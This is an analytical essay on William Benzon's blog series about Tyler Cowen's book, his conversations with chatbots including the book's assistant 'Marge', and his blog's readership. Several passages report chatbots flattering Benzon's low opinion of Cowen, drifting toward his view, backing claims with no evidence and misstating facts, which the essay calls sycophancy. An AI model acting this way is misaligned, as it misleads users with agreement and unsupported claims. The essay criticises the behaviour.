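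The assistant changed its account of Cowen during the conversation. At first it credited him with "epistemic humility rather than disdain" toward linguistics. A few exchanges later it described his "breezy dismissal" of the field, although the only new material it had was Benzon's opinion. It had also called Hays's work on machine translation a precursor of language models. The next morning it had no record of saying so and dated the work to the 1980s and 1990s, two or three decades too late. When Benzon pasted in its earlier paragraph, it replied, "I stand behind it".

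By the end, the AI was claiming that the engineers who built transformers had unknowingly implemented Sydney Lamb's semantic networks. Benzon added a note that the AI's first paragraph, probably the one with this claim, was "a bit of an exaggeration" but pointed in the right direction. His assessment is generous, because many people besides Lamb and the engineers treat meaning as a matter of relations.

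The series also led to a working paper, which New Savanna's *On Method* (2026) introduces as the transcript of a conversation Benzon had with Claude over three days in April, starting from Cowen's asset-price example. Benzon borrows Stephen Wolfram's distinction between processes that have a shortcut to the answer and "irreducible" ones, which one has to simulate step by step. The weather is irreducible, yet Google DeepMind's GraphCast learned from past weather to forecast it more accurately with less computing. Benzon calls such a system compressible and extends the idea to protein folding, chess and language. In his view, the models describe these systems but do not explain them, so economists still have to explain the patterns that machine learning finds. This is a better reply to Cowen than accusing him of giving up, because Benzon acknowledges what machine learning can do and identifies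 the work that remains.

### The book's examples, and the missing Kuhn

In *Marginalism as a tool for rhetorical analysis* (9 May 2026), an MR-AUX post on New Savanna, Benzon applies marginalism to Cowen's own history of it by asking how Cowen knew when his first chapter had enough examples. Readers learn less about the range of marginalism from each new example, but each still takes time that Cowen could spend on the rest of the book. Suppose a second example adds 10 units of value to the book, a third 7 and a fourth 4, while the time needed to write each one would add 5 if spent on other parts. Cowen should then stop at three examples.

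Benzon couldn't think of a way to get evidence for his idea and called it a nice story. The assistant usefully objected that writers don't choose from a fixed stock of examples. Cowen may have used his second example, about drivers in China who deliberately kill pedestrians they have hit, simply because it is hard to forget. But the assistant also said that the predictions from Benzon's idea "roughly match what's actually there". Benzon had described the examples in his prompt, so the match is no evidence for his idea.

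The assistant was unreliable even about Cowen's other books. In New Savanna's *Invention and Greatness* (2026), posted two days earlier, Benzon asked about *GOAT*, Cowen's book on the greatest economists. The assistant gave it the title of a book by Linda Yueh, counted David Ricardo and Alfred Marshall among Cowen's six candidates, and left out Milton Friedman. Benzon gave the right title in his introduction but printed the assistant's answer without correcting it.

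Benzon's best-known objection to any history of a scientific revolution came on 18 May, in New Savanna's *Why doesn’t Cowen mention Thomas Kuhn on scientific revolutions?* (2026). Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) compares a revolution to a Gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a duck suddenly sees a rabbit. The lines stay the same, but the viewer organizes them differently. Cowen instead writes of "seeing around corners". Benzon finds that metaphor empty because it suggests that the new idea was already there, out of sight, when the hard part was rearranging what everyone could already see.

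Kuhn's comparison does explain more, and a book about a scientific revolution could be expected to discuss him. But the duck-rabbit fits imperfectly, because a viewer can switch back to the duck, whereas Cowen stresses that economists can't unsee an insight once they have it. The assistant didn't mention this problem. It called Cowen's omission of Kuhn "damning" and, as Benzon's criticisms broadened, accused Cowen of "sophisticated branding over rigorous analysis". It suggested that Cowen might have avoided Kuhn deliberately, but its only evidence was that its searches had found no mention of Kuhn. Neither Cowen nor anyone else replied in the comments.

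The botany post, published a day later, made the complaint about lateness more concrete. Linnaeus based his classification on stamens and pistils, the sexual organs of plants. Benzon asked Google when botanists had learned that plants reproduce sexually, and its AI Overview dated the experimental demonstration to 1694. Linnaeus published in 1735, so he was hardly late. This is Benzon's strongest argument against Cowen, and it works whether or not one accepts cultural ranks. The two men agree more than Benzon's tone suggests, though. Cowen writes that people before modern geology lacked "the conceptual frameworks" to put their observations together, and Benzon responds, "There's my point, right there".

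### Cowen as Tycho Brahe

By June, Benzon was calling the book's assistant Marge. In the New Savanna post *Tyler Cowen, Tycho Brahe & Rank Shift @3QD* (2026), he recalls telling it, "So, he's the Tycho Brahe of economics." Brahe was a 16th-century Danish astronomer who made the best observations of the planets before the telescope. In his system, the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Johannes Kepler, who had worked for him, later used his observations to show that the planets, including Earth, travel around the Sun in ellipses.

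Marge worked out the comparison, matching Brahe's island observatory, Hven, with Emergent Ventures, Cowen's grant program. In Marge's account, Cowen was collecting people and ideas that someone else would one day put together, and his book was a sophisticated compromise that, like Brahe's system, kept the old central commitment. Benzon first thought of quoting this in the introduction to his collected posts, but then wrote it up separately as *Tyler Cowen is the Tycho Brahe of Economics*, which the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily published in mid-June. He quoted Marge's reply on the blog, so readers can see that the comparison was his and that Marge supplied much of the detail.

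Marge's version includes marginalism among the commitments Cowen's book preserves. That part doesn't fit, because the book predicts marginalism's decline, while Brahe never predicted that astronomers would stop putting the Earth at the center. Benzon had also complained in March that Cowen was giving up on human understanding too easily.

Benzon left cultural ranks out of the essay and realized only after publication how relevant they were. Brahe took part in the move from Ptolemy's Rank 2 astronomy to the Rank 3 astronomy that Copernicus began. Benzon used the case to correct the impression he and Hays had given that a culture jumps from one rank to the next. He writes that such shifts take decades or even centuries. He places Cowen in a shift from Rank 4 economics to a possible Rank 5, which "doesn't quite exist yet". Nobody can tell whether Cowen is its Brahe until Rank 5 exists.

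### Whose words, and whose ideas?

Benzon usually separates a conversation from his own introduction with a row of asterisks and says which chatbot he used. He adds his own subheadings in some posts and puts later comments in square brackets. For example, when Claude wrote an imaginary discussion among Cowen, Copernicus, Adam Smith and the marginalist William Stanley Jevons, Benzon inserted a note that Jevons did not use the phrase "marginal utility". In the botany post, he sets Claude's paragraphs as quotations and introduces each with Claude's name. He does not label the turns in the conversations with speakers' names, however, so someone reading a copied excerpt can easily lose track of who is speaking.

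Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy." Benzon's chatbots corrected him on facts but were much less resistant to his interpretations, especially his low opinion of Cowen. In March, before the name Marge came into use, the book's assistant pointed out that Ilya Prigogine's Nobel Prize was in chemistry, not physics as Benzon had written. In New Savanna's *Claude* (2026), the chess post labelled MR 5, Claude told him that the queen was a late European addition to the game. It also told him that chess may have begun with four players, a theory that historians have largely abandoned, so he needed to check the corrections too.

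Publishing the exchanges lets readers see which ideas Benzon brought and how he phrased his questions, but it doesn't supply the missing criticism. Readers who know no more economics than he does may miss the same errors, and he chooses which conversations to publish. A better test would be to start a new session without his papers or his opinion of Cowen and ask for the strongest case against the idea. Cowen's web page suggests using the assistant to build the best version of an argument, but Benzon didn't ask it to do that for Cowen in any of these exchanges.

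In New Savanna's *Creating Imaginary Bank Notes with ChatGPT* (20 June 2026), Benzon accepted a prediction from ChatGPT that he could easily have tested. ChatGPT had designed money for Kisangani, the imagined society in another of his projects, and Benzon wondered what he had contributed to the work. He suggested to ChatGPT that the same prompt would have produced a note with a different feel in a separate chat, without the project's documents. ChatGPT agreed and predicted that the result would be "thinner, more generic". Benzon didn't paste his prompt into a new chat to compare the two notes, though in 2023 he had opened new sessions to find out how earlier exchanges affected ChatGPT's stories.

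## Who reads the blog, and what part has Marginal Revolution played?

Many of New Savanna's page views have come from people interested in cartoons. When Benzon listed his ten most viewed posts in May 2021, three were about Disney films and three about Japanese animation. A 2010 post on sex and power in the anime *Ninja Scroll* ranked first, which Benzon found unsurprising because the film is popular and the post is about sex. The list also included a transcript of the podcaster Joe Rogan discussing a fight between Bruce Lee and Chuck Norris.

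None of the ten was about AI, but an all-time list favors old posts, and Benzon had been writing about GPT-3 for less than a year. A list he described in a 2024 post, *Keeping Score of my online action*, is a fairer test because it covers only the three months to late February 2024, after a full year of ChatGPT experiments. A post on literary critics came first, followed by posts on *Ninja Scroll* and Hayao Miyazaki's film *The Wind Rises*, and some comments on a podcast with Tyler Cowen. He didn't mention any of the ChatGPT posts.

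By then, his papers on Academia.edu had a total of 90,841 views. The most popular over the previous sixty days was a 2014 paper on the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will eventually transform the world in ways we can't predict. A paper on *Ninja Scroll* came second. Benzon was particularly pleased by how well a long study of *Heart of Darkness* had done, which he called "hard-core literary criticism".

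### Why views are not readers

The blog's page views jumped in 2017 and stayed high for about a year. Benzon has never found out why. He wondered about Russian bots but couldn't see why they would visit New Savanna for a year. Another rise began around August 2023 and was continuing in March 2025, when he wrote on New Savanna (2025) that he couldn't explain it either.

One person can account for several page views, and a program can load thousands of pages without anybody reading them. This has become a serious problem at RePEc, an index of economics research. For January 2026, RePEc (2026) counted 12,167,153 views of abstracts and 373,807 downloads, or about 33 views for each download. It blamed AI robots for making the view counts worse, said it probably couldn't fix the counts, and considered only the download figures believable. Robots might also have caused the recent rise in page views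 at New Savanna, but nobody has shown that they did.

View counts can also miss readers. The World Bank's *Most popular Development Impact posts of the past year* reports 416,715 unique visitors to its development blog in 2023, but notes that this total leaves out the many people who read the posts by email or in a feed reader. In 2021 Benzon found that his figures for individual posts were higher than those in his top-ten list, and he was fairly sure that the list was missing one or two posts.

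Such statistics can be misleading, as Benzon's comparison with Steven Pinker shows. In March 2025 Academia.edu ranked both men in the top 0.5 percent by views over the previous thirty days. Benzon said this seemed to imply that he was on a par with one of the world's best-known intellectuals, "which is absurd".

He was right, and the percentile doesn't imply it. On a site with a million authors, the top 0.5 percent would be 5,000 people, and the first might have hundreds of times as many views as the last. Pinker had 75 times Benzon's followers but only 2.9 times his total views, so Benzon had about 26 times as many views per follower. A likely reason is that Benzon distributes most of his work through the site, while people who want to read Pinker can buy his books.

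### What Cowen linked to

Benzon could explain only one of the spikes in his 2021 list. On 12 January 2020 he had posted *Hilary Hahn on daydreaming*, a partial transcript of a long video conversation in which Hahn, a classical violinist, describes letting her mind wander while she practices. Benzon, who daydreams when he practices the trumpet, connected this with the default mode network, a group of brain areas that neuroscientists associate with daydreaming.

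Cowen linked to the post the next day on Marginal Revolution (2020), as the fifth of seven items in "Monday assorted links". The whole entry reads, "Hilary Hahn on daydreaming as a form of practice." Benzon credits the link with the burst of views that followed, and sixteen months later the post was among the ten most viewed in the blog's eleven years.

At least one person who followed the link, the arts administration blogger Joe Patti, watched the whole interview and wrote about it. In *Daydreaming The Way To Better Performance*, he compares Hahn with a stage actor. If one actor says "I'm sorry" more defiantly than the night before, the other has to respond to the new delivery, and Patti was surprised to hear a classical musician describe something similar. He credits Benzon with the transcript and quotes from it, but he writes about Hahn and doesn't discuss the neuroscience.

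Benzon reports two more links from when Cowen was promoting *GOAT*, his book on the greatest economists. The book inspired Benzon to start a series on the greatest literary critics. Cowen linked to the first post on 6 December 2023, two days after it went up, and Benzon says the link "drove a lot of traffic" that day. The general rise in views had started months earlier, so this link can't have caused it.

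The other link went to the post on the podcast, in which Cowen had said he couldn't understand why 17th-century thinkers found supply and demand so hard, when he could explain it to a reasonably intelligent teenager. Benzon speculated that the idea had piggybacked on double-entry bookkeeping. The suggestion is appealing because a bookkeeper who enters every transaction twice, as a debit and a credit, is used to looking at an exchange from two sides. Benzon gathered that Cowen liked it, but it doesn't seem to have settled the matter for Cowen, who was still asking why economics developed so late when he wrote the book that set off New Savanna's 2026 series.

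These three links went to posts about a violinist, literary critics and the history of economics. Cowen may have linked to Benzon's work on language models at another time, but these links are not evidence that he brought it many readers.

### What Benzon takes from Cowen

Marginal Revolution has had a clearer influence on what Benzon writes about. He has read it daily for about fifteen years and often finds subjects there. His first GPT-3 paper began as a comment on one of Cowen's posts, and Cowen's books prompted the series on critics and the one on marginalism.

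Benzon also found more discussion in Marginal Revolution's comment section than on his own blog. Cowen's GPT-3 post had 52 comments by early August 2020, when Benzon published New Savanna's *GPT-3 Waterloo or Rubicon Here be Dragons* (2020), and he thought more than a few of them were good. His own announcement of the paper drew none. Even when people comment on New Savanna, there can be little discussion. A reader who signs as SD wrote most of the five comments under the March 2025 post on his statistics, and two of the five mainly pass on other people's writing. Benzon has often had to take his ideas elsewhere to have them debated.

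### Coleridge, Porlock and a beanstalk

In the spring of 2023 Benzon took one essay to several places within about a week. 3 Quarks Daily published "From 'Kubla Khan' through GPT and beyond" on 27 March. The next day he sent its opening paragraphs to the Humanist Discussion Group, a mailing list for people who use computers in the humanities. He also sent the essay with a covering note to Victor Mair, who featured it on Language Log in early April.

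The magazine 3 Quarks Daily published the essay and has continued to publish Benzon, including the piece on Cowen and Tycho Brahe. The Humanist message was an announcement Benzon wrote himself, so it is evidence of whom he hoped to reach, but not of what they thought.

In his introduction on Language Log, Mair called Benzon "our most prolific humanistic commentator about GPTs" and added that he is almost as prolific as the GPTs themselves. This is friendly praise, but for quantity. Mair declined to summarize the essay, which he found "far too protean and elusive", and quoted from it instead. He ended with four questions of his own about what language models can do better or worse than people, and what they can do that people don't want them to do.

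Few of the 22 comments take up Mair's questions or Benzon's argument. Nine are about science fiction and comics that feature the person from Porlock, the visitor who Coleridge said interrupted him while he was writing "Kubla Khan". One reader remembered a story in which a time traveler sets out to stop the interruption and ends up causing it, and the others tried to identify the story's author. Another reader objected to Benzon's use of the word "crazy". The only direct reply to his complaint that AI companies ignore linguistics was the quotation from Fred Jelinek about firing linguists.

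Two and a half weeks earlier, Benzon had received a much more useful response on the same blog. Mair's short post *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* consists mostly of one ChatGPT story, along with a brief exchange in which Benzon says he is looking for a statistician to help him work out what the repetition means. The post drew thirty comments, many about whether ChatGPT plans its stories.

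After trying some prompts of his own, Chester Draws came to agree with Benzon that something must be directing the program from the start. When he asked for some virtues of Mao Zedong, ChatGPT gave him a numbered list, and he argued that it wouldn't have begun with a "1" unless it "knew" that more items were coming. The "1" suggests that the program was set to produce a list, but it could have done so without having selected a second virtue yet.

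DJL, who attributed any planning to scripts on top of the language model, continued to disagree and called it silly and unhealthy to keep ascribing mental states to a computer program. Benzon asked where the scripts had come from. He said that if the model had learned them from its training text, they were the "global plan" he was arguing for. His question narrowed the dispute to where the plan is stored, which researchers can investigate by looking inside a model.

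The two discussions probably differed largely because of what Benzon gave people to discuss. The essay covers more than fifty years of his intellectual life, and a reader can enjoy it without finding anything to dispute. The beanstalk post reports a single odd result that anyone with a ChatGPT account could check, and Benzon made a definite claim about it in the comments.

### From recommendation to use

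Some readers recommended the experiments independently of Benzon and may have found them without his help. *Sources* (2023), one reader's annotated collection of links about language models, includes his early ChatGPT work in an entry from February 2023. The compiler liked that Benzon avoided both "goofy enthusiasm" and predictions of the end of the world, found some of the testing goofy, and recommended the piece for "open-minded fun and education". That description seems fair, since Benzon's experiments included asking ChatGPT to make a giant milkshake the hero of a fairy tale.

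Benzon cross-posts his work on LessWrong and cites it as evidence in discussions there. In one comment on his profile there, *The Story of My Intellectual Life*, he responds to the idea that language models just memorize. He writes that ChatGPT recognizes Hamlet's soliloquy from syntactically coherent phrases but needs more prompting with incoherent ones, and he links to the third version of his working paper on memory. The comment is firmer than the experiments justify, but a reader could learn this only by following the link.

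The political scientist Henry Farrell came closest to Benzon's ideas in *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, an essay for his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Farrell starts from Albert Lord's *The Singer of Tales*, a study of singers in 1930s Yugoslavia who could not read but could perform very long epics. Lord found that they composed each song afresh every time, using stock phrases and stock scenes such as a council before a battle, and adjusted it to their audience, although they believed that they repeated it exactly.

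Farrell argues that a language model resembles the tradition these singers drew on, because it too holds a large store of formulas and can recombine them endlessly. He doesn't think it resembles the singers, who have intentions and a relationship with their listeners.

Farrell says the comparison isn't original and traces his version to a remark by the statistician Cosma Shalizi. He also credits the engineer Kush Varshney with reaching it independently. In a bracketed update, he then names Benzon and David Smith and guesses that there are others. He was acknowledging that Benzon had made the same comparison, and his argument doesn't rely on anything Benzon wrote.

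The stories that Benzon got from the prompt "story" could have given Farrell an example from an actual language model. Farrell mostly illustrates his argument with Lord's singers and the novels of Gene Wolfe. Lord says we can't properly speak of variants of an oral epic, because "there is no original to be varied". Benzon's stories fit this description well, since nearly all of them follow the same path and none is the source of the others.
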